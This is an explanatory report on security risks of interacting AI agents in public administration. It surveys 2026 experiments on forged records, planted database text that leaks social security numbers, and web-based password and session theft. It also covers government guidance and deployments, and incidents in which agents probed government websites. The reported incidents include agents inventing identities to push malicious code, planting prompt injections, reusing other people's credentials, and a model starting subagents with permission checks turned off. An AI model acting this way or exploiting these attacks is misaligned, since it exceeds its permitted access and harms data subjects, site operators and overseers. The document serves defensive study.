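*Mind Viruses* (2026) comes closer to measuring the chance that an infection passes from one agent to another. Its agents met in pairs, lost their chat history after each session and relied on files for continuity. An agent counted as infected only if the idea entered its files along with directions likely to make it spread the idea. In one example, about 16% of agents were infected at the third step of the chain. At that rate, each infected agent would have to meet more than about six others for the idea to keep spreading.

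Several attempts to spread attacks between agents mostly failed. In a group chat in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), one agent revealed a secret, but the two others did not repeat it. The researchers also attacked a system in which a lead agent coordinated several others. One text failed in all five trials, then worked in three of five when they repeated it up to 15 times. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), which tested teams of simulated robots, a compromised first robot contaminated the second in 100% of runs with a team of two and 60% with a team of three. Each of these results comes from about five runs, so they show little more than that spread is not inevitable.

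### False records that pass as findings

An attacker can plant false records for an agent to find, without giving it any instruction. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this kind of attack with 180 questions about fictional events, so that no model could answer from memory. For each question, they put the genuine record in a store of files with one or more forgeries. Each forgery carried two clues: it was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the registration line found on every genuine record.

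The tests used two commercial coding products, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6-sol. The strong model either searched the files itself or delegated the search to a second agent and answered from that agent's report. In the main tests, the second agent ran on a cheaper model, Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6-terra in Codex. The table shows on how many of 180 questions the system adopted the forged answer.

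| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model delegates to cheaper one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false note by a senior archivist | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several kinds of forgery together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false note by a senior archivist | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation to an equally strong model added almost no errors, and delegation produced none when the files contained no forgeries. The increase came from having a cheaper model read the forged files. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because in the second row the pair did considerably better than the cheaper model alone. But an agency that tested only Opus 5 would have expected one error in 180 and got as many as 75.

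One possible explanation, based on Claude Code's records, is that warnings were lost between the two models. In the second test, Opus 5 noted the missing registration line in all 180 runs when it opened the files itself, but the cheaper model's report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180. Even with the warning, Opus 5 adopted the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs, compared with 54 of the 84 runs without it. In the test with the archivist's note, the loss of the warning did not predict errors, so it is at best a partial explanation.

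The main results depend on forgeries that the strong model can catch. Codex's strong model, working alone, accepted a different kind, a notice that an earlier record had been amended, in 172 of 180 runs, so delegation could do little to raise the rate. When Wang and Mannby removed both clues from that notice, Opus 5 alone accepted it in 175 runs. Planted instructions failed everywhere they tried them. Low rates of successful prompt injection are therefore a poor guide to this danger, because Opus 5 resists nearly every injection but doesn't have to do anything unusual to act on a false record.

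In another small test, with a policy archive, the strong model made no errors in 20 questions when it worked alone and 14 when it delegated. The attack failed in a code repository, where a single search was enough to check the claim.

Wang and Mannby also simulated a longer chain. An attacker argued with a worker agent until it accepted a false answer. The worker then reported to an aggregator, an agent that combines the reports of others. The five aggregators, which included Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, made no errors in 780 cases with an honest worker. When the worker had been misled, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 cases. They made no errors when they also received the original source. The aggregator had no contact with the attacker, so it would be no better able to catch the error if the worker had misread a document instead. The eligibility agent in the benefits office is in the same position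 when it finds a rent of 9,000 in the case file.

### Leaks through agents with legitimate access

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, tested whether access controls prevent leaks when several agents work together. They built a personnel system with an orchestrator that divides up the work, a database agent, and an agent that sends emails. The database had a public table and a private one with social security numbers. When a user without special privileges was logged in, the database agent could not read the private table or even tell that it existed.

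The attacker, who had no such privileges, placed text in a field of the public table. Later, a staff member with full privileges asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the planted text, retrieved the private numbers using the staff member's privileges and sent the orchestrator a request to forward them, and the email agent sent them. This is a confused deputy attack spread across three agents, because each agent used access it legitimately had.

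The team ran 3,000 trials per model, half of them using attacks that assumed no knowledge of how the database was organised. In that half, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in 7 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20 and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56. Larger databases did not consistently protect against leaks. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did not leak in these trials. Naik and colleagues calculate that even a rate of one in 500 could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days.

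Failed attacks also made answers to ordinary questions less accurate. With the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1 answered 98% of these questions correctly without planted text and about 65% with it.

The researchers then mixed their most and least resistant models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, the system leaked once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, leaks were rare or absent. In the first arrangement, GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted text, which hid the text's purpose from the orchestrator. Much as with the forged archive, a weaker model removed the signs that would have alerted a stronger one.

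### One agent against several on the same task

Most of these experiments compare models or attacks. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers have to give the same task, model and tools to both a single agent and a group. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) did this with web tasks, comparing a single agent that had every tool with a group made up of a dispatcher, an agent with sole access to stored passwords, and five specialists that could ask one another for help. The attacker controlled only web content.

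In the first attack, an email linked to a fake login page that collected the user's password. In the second, a forum post offered a supposed fix for a checkout error, and the fix sent the attacker the data that kept the user logged in. Each percentage below is the share of 36 runs in which the attacker got everything.

| Model | Password theft, one agent | Password theft, group | Session theft, one agent | Session theft, group |
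|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

The two large increases, for GPT-5.4 on passwords and Sonnet 4.6 on sessions, are far too big to be chance, but a difference like 58% against 67% amounts to only three runs. In the password attack, the agent that held the passwords got its request from another agent and submitted them without checking the site. In the session attack, one agent saved the sensitive file, and by the time a second request came to upload it, the conversation no longer showed what the file contained.

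Where a single agent nearly always failed to resist an attack, a group could hardly do worse. GPT-5.2 resisted session theft better as a group than as a single agent. However, in 22 of 26 unsuccessful attacks on groups of GPT agents, an agent stopped because it wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, not because it recognised the attack. The same mistake would have stopped a legitimate task.

Malla and Siby also designed an attack that needs more than one agent. Web pages led two agents to keep delegating to each other until the run crashed. Across all conditions, the attack succeeded in 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Sonnet 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Sonnet 4.6, which usually warned the user. This is the clearest case of a risk that interaction creates, though the crash depended on how one software framework, CrewAI, handles unfinished requests.

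In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared 13 arrangements of agents under a different threat, a user who asks for something harmful. A single agent running on GPT-4o completed 10% of 100 harmful browser tasks. Adding an orchestrator above one agent that carried out its plan cut this to 5%, because the orchestrator refused more often. When the orchestrator divided the work among two to four specialists, they completed 27% to 38%. Each specialist saw only a small step, such as a click or a form entry, and had no reason to refuse it. Four specialists without an orchestrator, each able to see the whole request, completed 7%.

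The ranking of the arrangements changed with the task. A single agent completed 9.4% of harmful coding requests. Every multi-agent arrangement completed more, and a chain of four specialists completed the most, at 42.5%. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, however the researchers divided the roles.

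Naik and colleagues also ran their database agent alone and then under an orchestrator, with the attacker now trying to copy private data into the public table. With GPT-4.1, the attack worked once in 167 to 250 queries on the lone agent and once in 42 to 63 with the orchestrator. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it worked slightly less often with the orchestrator, once in 24 to 62 queries compared with once in 23 to 39 on the lone agent. Adding more agents for emails, reports and calendars produced no consistent pattern.

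These mixed results are compatible with the OpenClaw experiment, in which dividing tools between agents stopped nearly all the attacks that had succeeded against a single agent. In Malla and Siby's group of agents, any specialist could ask the password agent for help, so giving that agent sole access to the passwords did little to protect them.

### Failures without an attacker

Groups of agents also fail at ordinary work. Cemri and colleagues (2025), whose work Hagag and colleagues summarise, examined more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems and identified 14 ways they fail. Some of these failures appear as side effects in the security experiments. Besides the agents that stopped over a supposedly missing tool, Malla and Siby found one that summarised a forum post without reading its body, and the rest of the group worked from that summary.

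Hagag and colleagues measured the effect on harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In the browser, groups of three or four specialists under an orchestrator completed 97.6% of tasks, compared with 92.9% for the single agent. On 50 coding tasks, the single agent completed 58%, while groups of specialists completed only 38% to 48%. A system whose orchestrator reviewed progress after every action completed 70%. Connecting agents can therefore correct errors as well as add them. In the browser, the arrangements with specialists completed the largest shares of both harmless and harmful tasks, so a test of ordinary performance can mislead about safety.

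A model can also weaken the safeguards on its subordinate agents. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of cases, Mythos 5.1 started such agents with their permission checks turned off to finish a task.

### How closely the tests resemble a public office

Kim and colleagues rank attackers by their access. They describe an outsider who can only alter material that an agent may later read as the most constrained attacker and a highly realistic one, and an attacker inside the system as more dangerous but less practical. By that standard, the tests with forged files, false web pages and planted database entries are the most relevant to government, because public offices have to accept documents from strangers. The simulation of a million agents is the least relevant. In Microsoft's tests, which fall in between, the attacker has an account on the agents' own platform.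 A benefits office would not give the public such an account, but an open network of agents acting for citizens and agencies might.

Even the experiments with realistic attackers gave those attackers some help. Malla and Siby's simulated user told the agents to follow the link and to apply fixes from online forums. Wang and Mannby forced the strong model to delegate. Naik and colleagues left open how the planted text would get into a real database.

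Many of the tested models are old, so the results for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini should not be read as rates for the best models of late 2026, though they may still be relevant to cheap models. Wang and Mannby point out that delegating to a cheaper model can cut the price per token tenfold, which gives a large office a strong reason to have a cheap model read incoming documents. The newest strong models in these multi-agent experiments, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, still accepted false reports from cheaper assistants.

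The attackers in these experiments are closer to what a government would face than the tasks are. The agents shopped, wrote code, answered questions about invented people and searched personnel tables of at most 100 rows. The policy archive most resembles a government file store, but that test had 20 questions. None of the experiments followed a false entry through an eligibility decision to a payment. The measurements are also noisy. When Wang and Mannby repeated a run on the same fact, the two results disagreed 13% of the time.

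Most of the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas CAISI recommends that testers adapt their attacks to each new system and count repeated attempts. A real attacker would adapt and retry, so the attack success rates for a given system could be too low even where the researchers gave the attacker generous access.

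## What security agencies and researchers infer from scenarios and expert opinion

None of these experiments followed a false record from an application to a payment, so a public office considering agents has to rely partly on judgement. Security agencies and researchers have offered scenarios of possible failures, and some have collected the views of people who study or build agents.

### The joint guidance of five countries

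The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a short invented case. They present no measurements of their own.

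| Risk group | What can go wrong | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An attacker enters a customer support system through a scheduling tool and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
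| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys a malicious request | An insider asks a software-update agent to tidy up the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them |
| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | Agents pass unclear subtasks around until the system is overloaded, then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an outcome | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show where the error began |

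The procurement case is the closest to everyday government work. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. These actions trigger no alarm, and the logs attribute them to a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

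The procurement agent is a confused deputy, and the attack would succeed even if it were the organisation's only agent. Other agents' trust in it would matter afterwards, for example if an accounts agent paid invoices under an altered contract without any checks, but the agencies do not discuss that stage.

The structural case depends on interaction between agents. A small flaw in coordination makes agents repeatedly plan the same work, and the extra traffic strains the system. As parts of the system fail, agents produce invented results that others accept. One agent then picks a malicious outside tool and receives harmful instructions from it, which compromise a second agent and expose sensitive data. The system loses availability, integrity and confidentiality in a single sequence. Parts of this sequence have happened in experiments, though none of the experiments produced all of it. Malla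 and Siby's agents delegated to each other until the run crashed, and Wang and Mannby's strong models accepted false reports from weaker ones.

Cases like these can show that a path to harm exists, but not how often anyone would complete it. A security team can check its own office for the same conditions. The procurement case requires at least four: excessive access, no later review, a compromised tool and no alarm. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. The agencies give no such figures, and nobody could derive them from the story. Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to happen exactly as told. However, an attacker needs only one of many paths, so the office could be unsafe even if this one is unlikely.

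### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Before automating a repetitive task, organisations should consider whether they could reduce or drop it. Until security practices and standards mature, they should prioritise containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

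Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of the agents in the benefits office, because the intake agent reads bank statements and the eligibility agent's decisions can determine whether someone can pay the rent. It would still allow an agent that answered general questions about opening hours and forms.

Some governments are preparing for much more than that. The British government has described an agent that would change official records for people moving home. The Australian government advises that a person should approve payments beforehand, which implies that agents will be involved in them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

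The guidance also recommends both agreement among several agents and human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks. The agencies probably mean the limit to low-risk tasks as a starting point, because they also recommend extending an agent's access and autonomy in stages. They advise continuous evaluation to decide when to move to the next stage, but they set no threshold for it. A government body under pressure to cut its backlog could therefore move quickly to sensitive work while claiming to follow the guidance.

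### Where one organisation's control ends

Most of the joint guidance concerns agents that an organisation can configure, or at least choose. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined what happens when those agents interact with somebody else's agents. Their August 2026 report for the Australian AI Safety Institute distinguishes three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

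The first tier is singular governance, as inside the benefits office. The second is federated governance, where the office and the tax authority would rely on common rules or a mediating body. The third is open environments, which have no common authority. Each tier keeps the risks of the one below it and adds new ones, and with each step up a single organisation controls fewer of the remedies.

One reason is that each organisation sees only its own part of an exchange. If the benefits office's records agent asks the tax authority's agent for a claimant's income and receives a wrong figure, neither body can reconstruct the whole error alone. The office's logs show the figure it received, while the tax authority's logs may show how its agent produced it. The office also needs the tax authority's cooperation to inspect the other agent's instructions or test the combined system.

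Mistakes are also harder to undo when they involve another organisation. Staff can restore an earlier version of a record within their own office, but once an agent has sent data outside it or made a binding commitment, the office needs the other organisation's consent, a contractual procedure or a court, all of which are far slower than the agents.

Even a fixed message format does not guarantee that both agents will interpret a message the same way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "authorised", which could mean in one agency that a supervisor approved a change and in another that the claimant consented to it. Both agents would process the message correctly by their own rules, and neither would report an error.

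An organisation also loses control over how similar the agents are. It can choose different models for its own agents, but it normally cannot see or influence which model an outside agent uses. Two agencies could depend on the same model without knowing it, unless their agreement required them to disclose which models they use.

Differing interests can make a shared service unavailable. If agents from several agencies use a service with fixed capacity, each may take as much as its task requires, and together they may exhaust it. Restraint by one agency would not prevent this, because the others could use the capacity it left. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared framework has to enforce limits, for example through quotas. It also has to provide the common definitions, joint tests and dispute procedures that no participant can impose alone.

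Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, but warn that organisations can misjudge which tier they are in. If the benefits office designs a web form for people and a claimant's AI assistant fills it in, the system contains an agent that the office doesn't govern. A public body that has to accept applications from everyone may be unable to prevent this.

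The three tiers are a way to sort risks and assign responsibility for them, not to measure them. Reid and colleagues drew on published research, including simulations, and on consultations with industry. In those consultations they rarely found deliberate coordination between agents, even within one company, so their claims about the higher tiers are largely forecasts.

### A welfare system of interacting agents

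Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, worked out a social welfare scenario in much more detail in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). In their scenario, public authorities use agents to check claims, pay benefits and investigate fraud, while citizens have agents that apply on their behalf. The result is what they call implicit social scoring, a rating of citizens that nobody designed but that affects their chances in life.

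The scenario begins when a woman's agent applies for housing benefit and the authority's agent estimates the risk of fraud. The law forbids it to use her ethnicity, but her postcode and household size correlate with ethnicity, and it rates her "high risk". Agents at other authorities receive this label without the data or model behind it and treat it as a fact about her, like her age.

Those agents then make their own assessments. Because they use similar data and scoring methods, they tend to reach the same result, and each rating seems to confirm the others. This agreement is weak evidence that the rating is correct, because the agents also tend to make the same errors.

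The shared rating then affects how authorities distribute money and attention. Inspectors check people with the label more often and find more violations, which appears to justify the label. Some people respond by applying for fewer benefits. The agents may flag this as suspicious or treat it as a sign that need has fallen, which can lead to budget cuts. Finally, citizens stop trusting the authorities, and their agents may stop cooperating too.

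The main precedent is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible welfare and tax fraud. Darius and colleagues report that the authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods, could pass its risk flags to other agencies and did not inform the people it flagged. SyRI supports the parts of the scenario about biased flags, their spread and the loss of trust. But it was not a system of interacting agents, and Darius and colleagues know of no such system in welfare. Their idea that agents would settle on common standards for judging people rests mainly on research into how norms emerge among artificial agents. They present the scenario as plausible but not inevitable.

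Most of the harm in this scenario lies outside information security. There is no intruder, and the agents may be using only data they are permitted to use. A system with perfect access controls could still discriminate and lose the public's trust. The label is a security matter in a broader sense, because an estimate has been recorded as fact and the records are no longer correct. It is doubtful that this also counts as "improper modification" under the US definition, since every agent that copied the label had permission to do so. Sharing the label could also breach confidentiality if the law did not allow the other authorities to have it.

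The scenario more closely resembles an attack when citizens' agents discover loopholes in official procedures. Connected agents could quickly share a loophole and use it to obtain benefits they would not normally receive, until the authorities closed it. The welfare scenario includes no deliberate attacker, but the spread of labels would also help one. An attacker who planted one false "high risk" label could rely on the authorities' own agents to distribute it.

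### What experts and developers report

In March 2026, thirty experts from universities, industry and government met in Valencia for a three-day exercise in horizon scanning, a method for identifying future problems in a fast-changing field. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) describes the procedure and results. The experts worked in three groups, and facilitators combined the groups' ideas after each session. On the first day they imagined uses of agents and the problems these might cause, on the second they discussed why the problems would be hard to solve, and on the third they proposed research and other action.

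The results fall under four themes: who is responsible, what users can consent to, whom an agent serves, and what happens when something breaks. Several problems arise only when agents pass work to other agents. If a person withdraws consent halfway through a task, for example, the withdrawal may not reach a second agent that already has the data. Tracing an error across agents requires detailed logs, but logs of a medical or benefits case would contain intimate information that someone could steal or misuse. An agent may also behave differently when connected to other agents than when tested alone.

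The exercise produced a list of concerns, without votes or probabilities. The list is evidence that informed people consider these problems important, but it does not show how many of the thirty participants agreed on each one. The participants concentrated on the security and privacy of users, so they said little about the particular duties of public offices.

People who build agents see the risks differently. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for about an hour each. Two of the 35 worked on products for government and the public sector, and none was a public official. Each developer ranked five risks that applied to their product, then mapped the causes, consequences and countermeasures for one risk their team had tried to reduce.

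Nineteen developers cited the risk of inaccurate results, which get worse as errors build up over many steps, and 16 cited actions that nobody could explain or trace. Fourteen cited leaks of personal or proprietary information, ten cited attacks on the tools and data that agents use, and seven cited errors that accumulate across the parts of a system. One of those seven, who had built a multi-agent system, described the problem as "multiple agents, so multiple points of failure".

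One of the two developers with a public-sector product worried that an agent could break the rules its developers had written for it, so that "the constraints are not really constraints". The same developer regarded the agent as just a tool and thought the office worker would be to blame if it didn't work well. On that view, an official would be answerable for an agent that might break its developers' rules.

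The developers prioritized risks that threatened their product's performance, user adoption or legal compliance. Twenty-two said that protective measures added engineering costs. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks in components that other teams had built or that they considered outside their role. In one case, another team did not treat a vulnerability in its tool as urgent, so the developers who depended on the tool had to work around it. This happened inside a single company, which in Reid and colleagues' terms has authority over the whole system. Two government departments with separate budgets would probably find it even harder to decide who should fix such a flaw.

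Lee and colleagues mainly found that developers often made agents safer by making them less like agents. The developers restricted the agents' tools, simplified their goals, added human approval or replaced free planning with a fixed sequence of steps. Seventeen participants also worried that protective measures were inconsistent, often because they relied on language models themselves. These counts show how many people raised a subject in conversation, not how often failures occur. All the participants worked for one company and had experience dealing with risks, so developers elsewhere may be less aware of them.

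### Existing practice or a new kind of analysis

The sources disagree about how much new thinking these risks require. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should protect them within their existing security frameworks. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that agents require "reconceptualisation rather than refinement" of basic ideas such as consent, traceability and certification. They argue that these ideas were made for systems with clear boundaries, predictable behaviour and actions that investigators can attribute to someone. Reid and colleagues, taking a middle position, would extend familiar organisational rules to agents, such as narrow permissions and audit trails, but they see no human equivalent for thousands of copies that share one flaw, or for failures that spread faster than anyone can intervene.

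The agencies' own cases suggest that existing security practices would help considerably. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in the procurement case, a fresh check of each request would hinder the attack on the support system, and checking that the requester is authorized would protect the firewall logs. Some of the problems from Valencia also resemble older ones. For example, a withdrawal of consent that fails to reach another agent is like an outdated permission stored on a computer. Engineers can address both by checking again before each use.

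In the structural case, each agent could pass its own test and the group could still fail, so the agencies agree that examining components one at a time is not enough. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, and its security extension. Analysts start with a loss that the organisation cannot accept, map what controls each action and what information the controller receives, and then ask when a normal action would lead to the loss. In the benefits office, the loss might be a pension or rent payment that goes to a stranger. A payment order could cause this loss if the account number has changed since the claimant last confirmed it. A test of the payment agent alone would miss the problem, because the agent is designed to pay into the account on record.

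The agencies therefore ask for both established security practice for each part and an analysis of how the parts work together. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but the case for it rests on argument. Neither the agencies nor Jenkins and colleagues report a trial in which system-level analysis found dangers in a group of agents that ordinary security testing had missed.

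## What government deployments and recorded incidents show

Public records only partly test these judgements. The official lists of government AI systems do not show which systems exchange work, and most incidents reported in 2026 happened while developers or evaluators were testing new models. However, some agents in those tests reached government websites, and some used information and access that other agents had left behind.

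### What governments run

The United States publishes a fairly detailed list of AI uses that federal agencies report each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees their spending and management. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses for 2025, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning the AI is the principal basis for an important decision or action. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half of its list, supported benefits processing and other services to the public.

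Estimates of the growth in federal AI uses differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. The lower figure fits the 2024 total of 2,133 in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). Changes in reporting explain part of the rise. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and told FedScoop that it had begun to include research projects. If NASA is excluded from both years, the increase of nearly 70% falls to about 51%.

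An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, mostly large departments, had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot. A chatbot that only drafts text leaves any action to the employee, but one that also searches the employee's mail and files is closer to an agent, because a stranger's email can then influence what it does with private material.

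Agents are harder to count, especially when they work together. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the form that agencies fill in. The form has fields for a system's purpose, stage, supplier and outputs, the general type of AI, and whether personal information is involved. It has no field for the records a system can change, the language model it runs on, or any other AI system it passes work to. The benefits office with five agents could appear as one entry or as five, and the handoffs would be recorded only if an official described them in a free-text answer. Because the form has no field for the language model, the list also cannot show how many agencies depend on the same one.

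Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact AI uses lacked some required details about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals.

Agencies can report some AI systems that read strangers' text with little description. OMB lets them use a short form for 20 common uses unless they are high-impact, and one of the 20 is sorting incoming email. This use exposes a language model to text from anyone who knows the address. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists email sorting with Microsoft 365 Copilot for between 1 and 100 users, and reports no AI beyond such commercial products. Agencies that report only such products may explain why Global Government Forum counts 56 agencies in the federal inventory and Brookings only 41.

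Auditors have not filled these gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has counted uses of generative AI, a category that can include both drafting tools and agents. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found 282 such uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) covers AI in cyberattacks and defence. Its policy options include more research on managing agents' identities and keeping autonomous AI out of consequential cybersecurity functions until it has been certified. It also describes attackers who used several agents together to test malicious software against security products.

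In May 2026, Australia's central government AI service, GovAI, consisted mainly of a chat assistant, training and shared access to models. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, describes a trial of GovAI Chat for up to 5,000 public servants. They could use it only with public information and material marked OFFICIAL, and the department was working towards approval for the more sensitive PROTECTED level. A second trial was to admit up to 20,000 people. GovAI also offers agencies a single gateway to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which lets the government apply one set of controls. However, an outage at the gateway could interrupt every agency that relies on it.

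Britain's announcement of AI helpers for people moving home describes what an agent could do with official records, which is weaker evidence than a running service would provide. Neither the American form nor the Australian briefing identifies a public authority whose AI agents act on one another's output. Such systems may exist, but they would be hard to find in these documents.

### Systems that governments run or use

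The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how attackers could use new models. In July 2026 it set agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It gave them open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

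In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code and tried to plant prompt injections where other AI systems might read them.

Unlike most incident reports, this one gives enough data to calculate a rate. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. The rate in an ordinary office should be much lower, because in these runs the filters were off and the task was to break into networks. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent believe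 the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that error.

The agents were supposed to work independently, but one left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI (2026) reports in its own account of the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Models from two competing companies had therefore shared access through a website that AISI never intended to link them. The attempt to plant code came from one agent, so this interaction widened the incident but did not start it.

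AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though in several cases only a person's alertness kept the agent from succeeding. General security monitoring detected the activity after three days. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, and AISI disclosed the incident about a week later. The agents did not attack AISI's systems.

EchoLeak, by contrast, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product for everyday office work. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed that a single email containing a prompt injection could have made Copilot leak information from a user's messages and files, without the user clicking on anything. They had reported the flaw to Microsoft months earlier, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers before the disclosure. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and no attacker is known to have exploited the flaw. The trade commission's inventory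 dates from January 2026, after the fix, so it does not show that the commission was ever exposed.

EchoLeak required only one assistant and no interaction between agents. The assistant had the same mix of abilities as the correspondence agent in the benefits office.

### Outside agents on government websites

Most incidents that reached government involved AI developers' agents. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on several federal websites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they accessed public information from the Census Bureau and from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites. OpenAI found no use of SEC accounts, no access to non-public data and no changes to SEC systems. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports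 that the agents also posted SEC information elsewhere on the internet without being instructed to. An SEC spokesperson confirmed that no non-public information was involved.

More is known about the Department of Education incident because outsiders at the research lab Transluce reconstructed it from public web records in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a department website with civil rights data on schools, including the failed break-in attempt that Kovacs reported. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of those matched one question from a public test of research skills, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per reported victim of race-related harassment. The agents had apparently been given a research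 task and had not been told to hack anything.

Spread evenly over a day, 200,000 requests come to more than two a second. The department found no effect on its website or databases, but a small office with an old server might have trouble serving the public under that load, even if the agents requested only published figures. Cable and colleagues told the department about the break-in attempt 100 days after it happened. OpenAI had not confirmed its agents' role in the attempt when Condon reported on it.

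The evidence about Library and Archives Canada is weaker. Cable and colleagues found 899 requests to its site on two days in May and June, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests were attempted attacks. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but the researchers do not confidently attribute the requests to the company. They also found agents probing or misusing sites of the White House, several US federal departments, and agencies in five states. They found no instance in which agents obtained non-public information.

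It is unclear whether the agents at the Department of Education influenced one another, because Cable and colleagues could see the requests but not the reasoning behind them. Many agents working separately on the same question would produce much the same traffic, so the volume could have arisen without any interaction.

Agents did exchange messages about other research tasks. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents that researchers linked to the same group retrieved crime figures from an FBI website using other people's access keys. The figures were public, but one person's key ended up in a university's visitor log that anyone could read. This small breach of confidentiality occurred outside the agency that had supplied the data.

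OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours of its September disclosure, its second such pause in three months. In October, the company said it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

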